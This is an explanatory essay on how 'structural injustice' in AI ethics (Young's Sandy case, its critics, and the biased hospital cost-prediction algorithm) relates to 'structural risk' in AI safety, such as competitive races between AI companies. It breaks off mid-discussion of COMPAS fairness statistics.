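# Structural injustice in AI ethics and structural risk in AI safety

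## What do "structural injustice" and "structural risk" refer to?

Structural injustice and structural risk refer to harm, or the danger of harm, that comes from the conditions under which many people act rather than from one person's malice or mistake. Structural injustice is such harm, or exposure to it, that counts as unjust, typically because it leaves a group open to domination or deprivation. Structural risk is the chance of harm from how AI changes incentives and environments, or from how these shape the way people build and use AI. AI ethics researchers took the idea of structural injustice chiefly from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who was writing about rents and evictions in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Structural risk came to AI safety from political science, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), asked policy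 analysts to look beyond accidents and misuse.

One example of what the ethicists mean by structural injustice comes from software that many American hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The software ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Nobody meant to exclude Black patients, but the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were just as ill. As a result, sick Black patients scored low and many missed out on the extra care, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019.

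A common example in AI safety is a race between companies. Suppose the managers of an AI company want to test a new model for three more months, but they cut the testing short because they expect a rival to release a similar model in one month. The rival's managers reason the same way and also cut their testing short. Nobody at either company wants a dangerous model on the market, but their combined decisions have made one more likely.

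### The two research communities

AI ethics research studies the present social effects of AI, focusing on fairness, accountability and justice. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, with much attention to highly capable future ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. Engineers later turned that worry into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Ethics research grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When an AI system does damage, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely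 to suspect that the system has absorbed an existing inequality and spread it further.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the study sorted papers by keyword and left out preprints, where much safety research first appears. Still, a gap this wide makes it easy for the two groups to use the same word in different senses without anyone noticing.

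Mutual suspicion also plays a part. Some ethicists argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to guide how models are built.

The difference in outlook shows in the vocabulary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. "Injustice" and "disparity" were among the words that turned up almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" belonged almost entirely to safety. Ethics researchers mostly wrote about injustice and tangible harm, safety researchers about risks they expected from AI's growing capabilities. Yet the two literatures have grown more alike over the years, with safety papers drifting towards ethics more than the reverse, and both now complain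 of inadequate governance. (Some of the convergence may be superficial, since researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.)

### Structure and agency

Social scientists use "agency" for what people choose to do and "structure" for the conditions they choose under. Those conditions include rules, incentives, resources, the positions people occupy and the physical environment that earlier decisions created. In a housing market, for example, the structure includes planning law and lending practices, but also highways and railway lines built decades ago. The same structure constrains people unequally, depending on their position. Young points out that a tenant looking for a flat, the owner of an apartment complex and the head of a zoning board all face constraints. The tenant, however, experiences the market mainly as a shrinking set of options.

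Zwetsloot and Dafoe define the word more compactly, as the environment and incentives of a situation. To tell a structural problem from one of agency, they suggest imagining that one person behaved differently. If a criminal uses AI to fake a politician's voice, stopping the criminal prevents the harm. If a self-driving car crashes because an engineer was careless, a more careful engineer would have helped. In a structural case, the level of risk would stay about the same. If a more cautious manager ran one of the two racing companies, the other company would still release its model early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

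Unlike snow, social structures do not build up on their own. Young warned against treating a structure as an object that stands apart from people and blocks their way. It exists only in what people do, and it lasts because they keep doing it. For example, families who believe that the suburbs are safer move there. The suburbs then get better schools and shops, the city loses money, and the belief comes true.

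AI companies may likewise have helped create the race that constrains them. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, blames the companies. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), that they had stalled broad regulation for years and that a law binding all of them might have kept the race from escalating. If he is right, the companies helped build the structure they now face, but the pressure it puts on each of them is still real, and a single company may be unable to undo it alone.

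### Harm, injustice and risk

A harm is a loss that somebody suffers, such as the loss of health, money, or a home. A risk is a possible harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Calling a loss an injustice, unlike calling it a harm, is a moral judgment that people had a claim to better treatment, which measuring the loss cannot establish by itself.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a harm an injustice. Young starts with how the harm came about. Lightning strikes a person by bad luck, whereas a shortage of decent cheap housing follows predictably from the normal working of markets, planning and finance. People cause the shortage together, even if none of them wants it, so it is open to criticism in a way that lightning is not. Luck egalitarians, such as Ronald Dworkin, focus mainly on whether the victims' circumstances are their own fault, and think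 society owes some compensation even to people whose trouble is pure bad luck. Young thought her own distinction was very important to a theory of structural injustice, but she did not defend it in the lecture.

A harm can have social causes without being unjust. A traffic jam is a fair example of structural harm, meaning harm that many people's actions within a structure combine to produce. Thousands of drivers make everyone late without intending to, but few people would call an ordinary jam an injustice. For Young, justice concerns whether institutions, taken together, expose people to domination or protect them from it, and whether they give everyone a chance to develop their abilities and live a good life as they see it. A jam would begin to look unjust if planners had run every bus line through the rich districts and left poor people to sit in traffic each day.

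Risk and injustice can also overlap. A tenant who could lose her home at a month's notice is badly off even in years when she receives no notice, because she has to plan her life around the possibility and has little power to argue with her landlord. Her exposure to harm can be unjust before any harm occurs. But a grave risk can raise no obvious complaint of injustice if everybody faces it equally and nobody gains from it.

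Structural injustice and structural risk also require different kinds of evidence. Investigators can check a hospital's records to see whether its software has passed over Black patients. Anyone who warns of a catastrophe that has not happened has to argue from models, analogies and smaller incidents.

### Collective-action problems

Much of the writing on structural risk relies on the idea of a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, suppose two AI companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The table shows how good each outcome is for one company, with higher numbers better. The same table applies to its rival.

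| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The company is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **The company rushes** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival is careful, the company does better by rushing (4 rather than 3) because it captures the market. If the rival rushes, the company still does better by rushing (2 rather than 1) because it at least keeps up. So it rushes whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Neither has made a mistake, and urging them to be careful would change nothing, because each already knows that both would be better off if both were careful.

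Much depends on the payoff of 4 for winning the race. If winning were worth only 2, perhaps because a carelessly built model endangers its maker too, a company that trusted its rival to be careful would want to be careful as well (3 against 2), and would rush only if it expected the rival to rush. The obstacle would then be mistrust, and a reliable way for the companies to check on each other might be enough to remove it. When winning is worth 4, they also need some penalty for breaking the agreement.

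AI companies now describe their own position in these terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules by which the maker of the Claude models manages catastrophic risk, gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for a large change made in February 2026. The earlier rules had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The company now reasons that the danger to the world depends on all developers, and that if the careful ones paused while the rest went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore sets out what the whole industry ought to do, and promises to stay in line with it only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If the company's account is accurate,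 it is in the milder version of the table.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had always had an escape clause, and kept every safeguard already in place. Their account is more exact than that of Axios reporters, who described AI companies as loosening their guardrails to be first. Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but they worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

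The pressure does show up in other companies' rules. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six have clauses for weighing a model's risk against what rivals have already released. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. Small increases in risk add up even though each may look harmless, and every relaxation can give the next company a reason to relax its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. The paper describes how standards could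 slip but does not show that any of these companies has yet used such a clause.

Competition does not fully determine what companies do, and a company in a race can evidently slow down, at least for a while. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that competition can also spread good practice, because talented recruits favour responsible employers and rivals then copy them. He still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The law is also part of the structure. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies would have to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and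 that some useful forms of agreement are legally difficult without government support.

### "Structural" and "systemic"

Many writers use "structural" and "systemic" interchangeably. Young called the injustice of the housing shortage "structural or systemic", and in a footnote she invited readers who prefer "systemic" to substitute it. But she avoided the word "system", which some sociologists, such as Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens, use where she writes of structural processes. She thought it suggested "more bounded unity" than she found in the social world. The renters, lenders, developers and transport planners whose decisions together produce a housing shortage belong to no single organisation and follow no common plan, so it would be hard to say where the system stopped or who was outside it.

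"Systemic" is also ambiguous in writing about AI. An "AI system" is a piece of technology, so a "systemic" failure could be a fault in the software or in the society around it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "systemic" both for the social impacts that ethicists study and for the slowly accumulating risks that some safety researchers study. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their cause. "Structural" can also be used loosely. When Roytburg and Miller call the divide between ethics and safety "structural", they mean that it shows in who co-authors papers with whom.

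The shared word "structural" is therefore weak evidence that ethicists and safety researchers are talking about the same thing. The two groups might be describing different ways in which the ordinary choices of many people lead to harm. They might also differ over who is harmed, who is responsible and what the remedy would be. Or the hospital software and the race between AI companies might be two examples of the same phenomenon, which the two groups identified independently.

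## How can there be injustice when nobody has done wrong?

The idea AI ethicists borrowed from Young depends on the claim that a person can suffer an injustice even though nobody in particular has wronged her. Young defended this claim in her 2003 lecture at the University of Kansas with the story of Sandy, an invented single mother. Many of Young's critics have since tested the claim on the same story.

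### Sandy's search for a flat

Sandy lives with her two children in a rented flat in the city centre. A developer buys the building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She does not much mind, because the building is falling apart and the rent seems too high. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall, spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, and hopes to find a flat closer to work.

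An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help her. But most of the homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few flats there are very expensive. Most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the far side of the city, and in the city itself she finds few that are decent, affordable and in a district safe for her children. Any of these would mean another long bus journey, so she decides to buy a car, and the payments reduce what she can spend on rent. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.

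After two months of searching, with the eviction date close, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. The landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, but she has spent her savings on the down payment for the car. She cannot take the flat, and because other landlords typically ask for the same deposit, the family may soon be homeless.

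Sandy has not been careless. She holds a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules, and even buying the car was sensible given the flats on offer. In Young's view, she was not merely unlucky either, because the shortage of cheap housing was predictable.

Young does not blame the landlord who sold the building, because neither law nor custom requires a landlord to find his tenants somewhere else to live. Requiring this would itself change the structure, since owners would then have more say over who lives where. Affluent young professionals who want to live in the city centre also play a part, because their demand gives investors a reason to pay for conversions. Some of them may know that buyers like them push out poorer tenants, but nobody can show that any one buyer's decision caused Sandy's landlord to sell.

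Young thinks that some of those involved in housing markets deserve blame and punishment, such as banks that refuse to lend in certain districts and landlords who let their buildings decay, as Sandy's own landlord seems to have done. Young claims only that nobody in particular is to blame for the general shortage of decent cheap housing. She also admits that some people would deny that Sandy suffers an injustice, but says she will assume for the rest of the lecture that Sandy does.

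### The parts of a structure

Young built her account of structure from the work of three theorists. One was the sociologist Peter Blau, who saw a society as a kind of space made up of positions that exist only in relation to one another. For example, a person can be a tenant only if someone else is a landlord.

Young's point that a structure lasts only because people keep acting it out comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described structure as rules and resources that people reproduce by using them. His own example was that someone who speaks a grammatical English sentence only wants to say something, but also helps to keep the language going. In the same way, a landlord who asks for three months' rent in advance follows a custom and helps to maintain it.

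Young worried that rules and resources alone made structure sound too much like something people produce on purpose, so she added two ideas from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. The "practico-inert" is his term for the lasting physical results of past actions, such as the family houses that builders long ago put up around Sandy's mall. "Counter-finalities" are results that nobody intended and that may even defeat what people were trying to do. Presumably nobody wants families to cut back on food and dental care to pay the rent, but once many families have to, that becomes one of the conditions under which everyone else acts.

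The political theorist Maeve McKeown objects that these parts do not fit together. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), which she edited with Jude Browne, she points out that for Giddens a structure exists only while people are acting. But a landlord has the power to sell or evict before he deals with any tenant, because the state backs his property rights. McKeown prefers the view of the sociologist Margaret Archer, who distinguishes structure from action. People inherit a structure, act within it, and together change it, usually into one that none of them wanted. Those who come next then inherit the changed structure.

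Most of what Young said about structures still holds after this correction, as McKeown accepts. But the correction affects the question of blame. If some positions carry more power than others before anybody acts, people in the more powerful positions have more room to act differently, and it is harder to treat everyone in the housing market as equally constrained.

### When a structure is unjust

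Young gave a formal definition in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. Sandy's city fits this definition because the market that threatens low-paid tenants with homelessness also offers affluent buyers a choice of renovated flats in the centre.

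Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher who contributed to the same collection, doubts that the second half is always necessary. Domination may require a dominator, but people can lose opportunities without anyone else gaining them. He adds that anyone who did profit from Sandy's loss would obviously owe her something, which would leave little to puzzle over. That doesn't seem to follow. The young professional who buys a flat in Sandy's old building has gained from the conversion, but it is far from obvious what she owes Sandy.

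Wolff's own account has four elements: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason for regarding that harm as an injustice. He includes the last because he thinks some structural harms are not unjust. He suggests several possible reasons. The group may already be disadvantaged, as Sandy was, so that the harm adds to earlier misfortune. People may have made plans based on reasonable expectations, like a family that moves to an area for its bus service just before the route closes. Or a change may harm a few people disproportionately, as when a small and otherwise sensible adjustment to the tax code puts small companies out of business. Wolff's criteria are broader than Young's definition, since a fairly prosperous shopkeeper could meet them.

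Other writers noticed this kind of harm long before Young gave it this name. In *Black Power* (1967), Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and Charles V. Hamilton compared two causes of death among Black children in Birmingham, Alabama. When white terrorists bombed a church and killed children, most people condemned the attack. But five hundred Black babies also died in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, and nobody had attacked them. Ture and Hamilton called the bombing individual racism and the infant deaths institutional racism.

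Two years later the peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed that violence is present whenever people's physical and mental condition is worse than it could be. He called the violence personal when somebody inflicts the damage and structural when nobody does. Wolff considers structural violence virtually identical to structural injustice. But Galtung's definition is so broad that it doesn't settle which of these shortfalls are unjust.

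The term "structural injustice" may have entered the newspapers through the Catholic Church. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, found it in an October 1971 *New York Times* report about bishops who wanted the Church to count such injustice as a sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted the idea but insisted that the sin always belonged to individuals. Secular philosophers disagree about Young in much the same way.

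### People who could have helped

McKeown thinks Young was too ready to treat everyone as powerless, and divides structural injustice into three types according to what people could foresee and whether anyone could prevent it.

| Type | What people intend or foresee | Can anyone put it right? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure** | Nobody intends it or could foresee it | No existing agent can; the whole structure would have to change | Possibly climate change |
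| **Avoidable** | It is foreseeable, even if nobody intends it | Powerful agents could, but fail to | Lack of decent housing |
| **Deliberate** | Powerful agents intend it because they benefit | Powerful agents could, but keep it going | Sweatshop labour |

Young presented the housing shortage as a case in which nobody is to blame. McKeown classes it as avoidable, because researchers have documented the problem thoroughly and governments have remedies available. She relies on the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who studied evictions in Milwaukee. He reported that about 90% of landlords in American housing courts have a lawyer, while about 90% of tenants do not. A programme that gave poor families in the South Bronx legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Desmond also proposed that the government give housing vouchers to every low-income family.

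The South Bronx figure is good evidence that many evictions are avoidable, but weaker evidence that the housing shortage is avoidable, because a lawyer who keeps one family in its flat does not create another flat for Sandy. Vouchers would have helped her more directly, perhaps by leaving her enough for the deposit. They would also cost a great deal of public money, so officials would have needed the support of legislators and taxpayers to provide them. McKeown can fairly reply that this is a lack of political will rather than a lack of power.

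McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is the clothing industry. Multinational companies lobby governments, write weak standards for themselves and manipulate consumers in order to keep labour cheap. Other people's actions sometimes prevent them from getting what they want, but she thinks that trying to keep an injustice going can be blameworthy even when the attempt fails. She doubts that there are any real cases of pure structural injustice. Even climate change hardly fits her definition, because scientists foresaw it and governments could have done much more about it.

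If she is right, Young's claim that nobody has done wrong holds in very few cases. Browne defends Young by narrowing the claim. She reserves the term "structural injustice" for harm that nobody can trace to particular wrongdoers, and treats harm that can be traced as ordinary wrongdoing, even where the two occur together. For example, a trafficker who exploits poor migrants is guilty of ordinary wrongdoing, but the poverty that made them easy to exploit is structural injustice if it cannot be traced to particular wrongdoers.

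Browne tests this on a thought experiment by the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who adapted it from Derek Parfit. Fifty million people each have a light switch that is also wired to a machine torturing one man. No single switch makes a difference he can feel, but together they cause him severe pain. Everyone knows about the connection, and they could rewire the network if they organised. Sangiovanni concludes that people who know their small actions combine to harm others, and who have a reasonable alternative, are at fault if they carry on. Browne answers that the wires make the case too easy, since anyone can follow them from each house to the victim. When a family rents a house in London to be near work, nobody can trace a similar connection to a particular person sleeping on the street, and the family could not solve the problem by renting somewhere else.

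Browne's reply works well for ordinary tenants and buyers, but less well for a housing minister, because we don't need to trace any particular eviction back to the ministry to see that the minister had the power to build homes. The narrower definition also guarantees that structural injustice has no identifiable culprits, but doesn't settle how much of Sandy's trouble is structural in that sense.

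### Laws that leave people exposed

Young concluded that the state was not to blame for Sandy's situation. She contrasted the case with Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's government razed shanty towns and evicted their residents, and with American rules that once kept Black and Jewish people from buying or renting property. She wrote that zoning laws and investment policies had contributed to Sandy's plight, but that none stood out as the major cause.

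The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou suspects this conclusion depends on Sandy being fictional, since Young never had to say which laws applied to her. Mantouvalou instead discusses a real man, Marcell, who was 26. He left college to support his partner and son and moved from London to Newcastle, where living was cheaper. In 2015 he was cleaning for an employment agency for fifteen hours a week at £6.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left him about £420 a month. He wanted to be a security guard but could not afford the £220 licence. He once lived on noodles for five months to buy a carpet for his son's visits. When he found more hours, he had to pay more of his rent himself, and he said he had been better off working fifteen.

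As in Sandy's case, nobody seems to have broken the law, but Mantouvalou argues that particular laws made workers like Marcell easy to exploit. In 2008, an English court heard the case of a woman who had worked for a London council through an agency for three years and lost her place when she fell ill. The judges acknowledged that agency workers had little or no protection but refused to treat the council as her employer. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 then allowed officials to cut the benefits of people who turned down such work. Mantouvalou calls the result a state-mediated structure of injustice, in which the law makes workers vulnerable and private employers profit from it.

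She considers the objection that a few unscrupulous employers can abuse any law, however well meant. She answers that the state becomes responsible when the exploitation is systematic and the authorities know about it, or ought to, even if they did not intend it. She cites a 2010 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Cyprus had violated human rights through a visa scheme for "artistes" that left women vulnerable to traffickers. The court has so far not ruled against a state for making benefits conditional on accepting work.

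A defender of Young can point out that Mantouvalou says only that officials may have pushed Marcell into agency work, and that the laws she identifies do not account for his debts, his separation from his son or the price of housing in London. Mantouvalou does not deny that injustice can occur without anyone doing wrong. On her argument, though, legislators who pass a law in good faith may be blameless at first, but not once the pattern of exploitation is plain.

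### Wrong without a wrongdoer

Suppose investigators blamed everyone who deserved it, including landlords, ministers and clothing companies, but this did not account for all the harm. It is not obvious why the remaining harm should count as unjust as well as bad. In *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the collection, Jugov (2025) observes that the concept of structural injustice seems to capture exactly this difference between unjust and bad. In *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) complains that McKeown explains the "structural" part far better than the "injustice".

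Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, has examined the problem most closely. He starts from the idea that victims of injustice have good reason to feel resentment or indignation. Someone who stubs a toe may get angry at the stone, but the anger is a kind of mistake, because the stone has not wronged anyone. So anyone who believes that Sandy suffers an injustice has to find culprits, explain how resentment can be appropriate without them, or concede that her situation is bad but not unjust.

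Estlund thinks the search for culprits can go much further than Young took it. Young cleared the people Sandy dealt with, but said little about lawmakers, lobbyists, voters and people who did not bother to vote. People can be at fault for negligence and for what they fail to do, even if they mean no harm. The culprits can also be dead, as when a builder ignored the safety code decades ago and wronged the victims of the building's collapse today. Much of the housing shortage, and much racial inequality, may result from old wrongs of this kind. But Estlund does not claim that this covers every case. Long-standing patterns can take years to undo even when everyone does all that morality requires.

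People's failure to solve a problem cannot explain why it was unjust to begin with, because the failure comes later. If Sandy's neighbours learn about the shortage and do nothing, they may be doing wrong, but the shortage came before their neglect. McKeown's category of avoidable injustice has the same difficulty. A government's failure to act may explain why people blame the government, but not why the original situation was an injustice.

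McKeown would answer that a structure is unjust when it leads to the domination or oppression of a group. Estlund's best-known argument targets answers like this. He imagines a town where the police prevent strong people from robbing weak ones, until a hurricane wrecks the force for several years. The strong can now rob the weak without fear of punishment, whether or not they choose to. According to an influential definition by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that is enough for domination. Yet a hurricane caused this, and it makes no sense to resent a hurricane. Estlund concludes that domination alone cannot make a situation unjust, and neither can inequality or any other social pattern that nature could in principle produce.

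Young could accept all this, since she agreed that Sandy would have been merely unlucky if a hurricane had blown her house away. But she thinks it matters that people produced the shortage together. Estlund asks why that should matter if none of them did anything wrong.

Stephanie Collins replies in *Rage Against the Machine* that Estlund misunderstands what a structure is by treating it as a state of affairs, such as an unequal distribution of housing, that could have a natural or a social cause. Young and the philosopher Sally Haslanger mean something more like a machine whose parts are people. It consists of roles, such as landlord and tenant, and persists as different people move in and out of them. A hurricane could produce the unequal distribution, but a structure in this sense is made of people and their relations, so Estlund can't separate it from them as he separates a situation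 from its cause.

Collins then argues that it can be appropriate to be angry at the structure itself. The purposes of blame include protesting and bringing others to a shared moral understanding, and anger can serve these purposes even if its target is not a person. A woman who rages against patriarchy may change how her neighbours see things without accusing any of them. This explains why her anger is more reasonable than anger at a stone. But the argument comes close to justifying anger by its usefulness, so Collins has to insist that only the purposes specific to blame count.

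Another possible reply is to give up the link between injustice and resentment. Plato and John Rawls both thought that a society could be unjust because of how it was arranged, whatever its members had done. Rawls held that even fair dealings between individuals tend to produce unfair background conditions over time. Estlund grants that major philosophers share Young's view, but he cannot see why Rawls called such a society morally wrong rather than badly designed. This reply would also disappoint many victims of structural injustice, who would have to accept that part of their anger has no proper object.

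Anyone who denies that purely structural wrongs exist has to explain why so many people think they see them. In the talk *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* (2025), Estlund compared the impression to the fear people feel on a high ledge they know is safe. Unequal structures closely resemble the results of deliberate favouritism, so people look for whoever benefits and sense a wrong even where nobody has committed one. In practice, though, the comparison may do little to discredit the impression, because if Estlund is right that old wrongs and negligence lie behind most familiar cases, people who sense wrongdoing in a housing shortage will usually be correct.

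## How do AI systems reproduce structural injustice?

Sandy is fictional, but researchers who study AI can sometimes examine what happened to real people. The best-documented case is the hospital software that ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Outsiders can rarely inspect commercial software of this kind, but for *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) had its input data, its scores and the patients' later medical histories. They also knew what its makers had designed it to predict, so they could work out where the bias came from.

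### The hospital algorithm

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Hospitals cannot know in advance who those patients are, so they assume the sickest will benefit most and use software to predict who will be sickest. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

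The software in the study used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, to predict how much their care would cost in the coming year. Its developers left out race. Cost was a reasonable thing to predict, because insurers record it precisely, sicker people usually need more expensive care, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

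Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. It asked the doctors of other patients in the top 45% to consider the programme. Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

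Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically. To estimate their share without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share rose to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the bias rather than what better software would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, which no software could have known for certain at the start.

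### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The software predicted costs well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among those with the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. Anyone who checked the software only against the costs it was built to predict would have found almost no racial bias.

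Spending is a poor guide to illness when some people find it harder to get care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it could not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, that some doctors treat Black patients differently, and that some Black patients distrust doctors. Software that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are, and better cost data would not have fixed this.

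The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays)** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
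| **Number of active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked as highest-risk. It also made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's actual enrolment rate.

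Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They agreed to develop a better version together, with the researchers working unpaid, and hoped to include it in a future release. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health software, according to *Research Insights*, a bulletin from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

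Changing the target was enough to remove most of the bias from the scores, without first making American health care fair. But the new target did not directly address the $1,801 gap, which came from the society that produced the data.

### From the research agenda to the setting of use

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim use the case to introduce a wider argument that unjust social conditions can affect an AI system at every stage of its development. (They misreport 17.7% and 46.5% as shares of all Black patients, but their argument does not depend on this.) In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) make a similar argument about medicine and give more evidence for the individual stages.

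Structural injustice influences AI systems before anyone has collected any data. Himmelreich and Lim think that powerful companies and institutions typically decide which problems researchers work on, because AI research is expensive. Lin and Chen report that in the United States cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Developers also need large collections of digital records, which rich countries are more likely to have. The funding gap and the uneven supply of records both make it more likely that developers will neglect sickle cell patients, though neither shows that any particular developer has done so.

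Training data can leave some people out. Most of the American medical data that developers use to train AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York, and one of the largest databases for skin cancer contains mostly light-skinned patients. Even complete data can record unequal treatment. Crime figures, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on where people commit crimes. Developers can include missing people by collecting more data, but more records of unequal treatment will only describe that treatment more precisely.

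Somebody also has to turn a vague idea such as "health", "creditworthiness" or "academic potential" into a quantity that software can predict. The hospital software went wrong at this stage. Himmelreich and Lim stress that these choices are not purely technical. A developer who records gender as one of two values, for instance, takes a position on what gender is.

Developers must decide whether to include race in the data their software uses. Leaving race out did not protect Black patients in the hospital study, but including it can also do harm. Lin and Chen describe a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can safely attempt a vaginal birth next time. It took race as an input and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success. The reason for their lower success rate in past births is unclear, but these women may have received worse medical care. If so,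 the effects of worse care became a reason to offer Black and Hispanic women fewer options.

Software that works equally well for everyone can still have unequal effects once people use it. Himmelreich and Lim imagine police installing number-plate cameras along main roads where Black Americans are more likely to live. Even if the cameras misread every driver's plate equally often, Black drivers would pass them more often and so face more false accusations. Lin and Chen expect something similar in medicine, where a rich hospital may use diagnostic AI to assist its doctors, while a poor one may have to rely on it in place of doctors it cannot afford.

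The evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the effect of changing the target while keeping everything else the same. No similar experiment can show how medical research would have developed with a different set of funders. The claims about research agendas are plausible, but they rest on evidence of unequal funding and a reasonable guess about how developers respond to it.

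### Why equal statistics may not be enough

Computer scientists usually look for bias by checking whether some statistic is equal across groups. They have many statistics to choose from, and these can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, and other defenders replied that people with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate, whatever their race.

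Both sides can be right. Suppose a program is equally well calibrated for two groups of 100 people but labels more of the first group high-risk.

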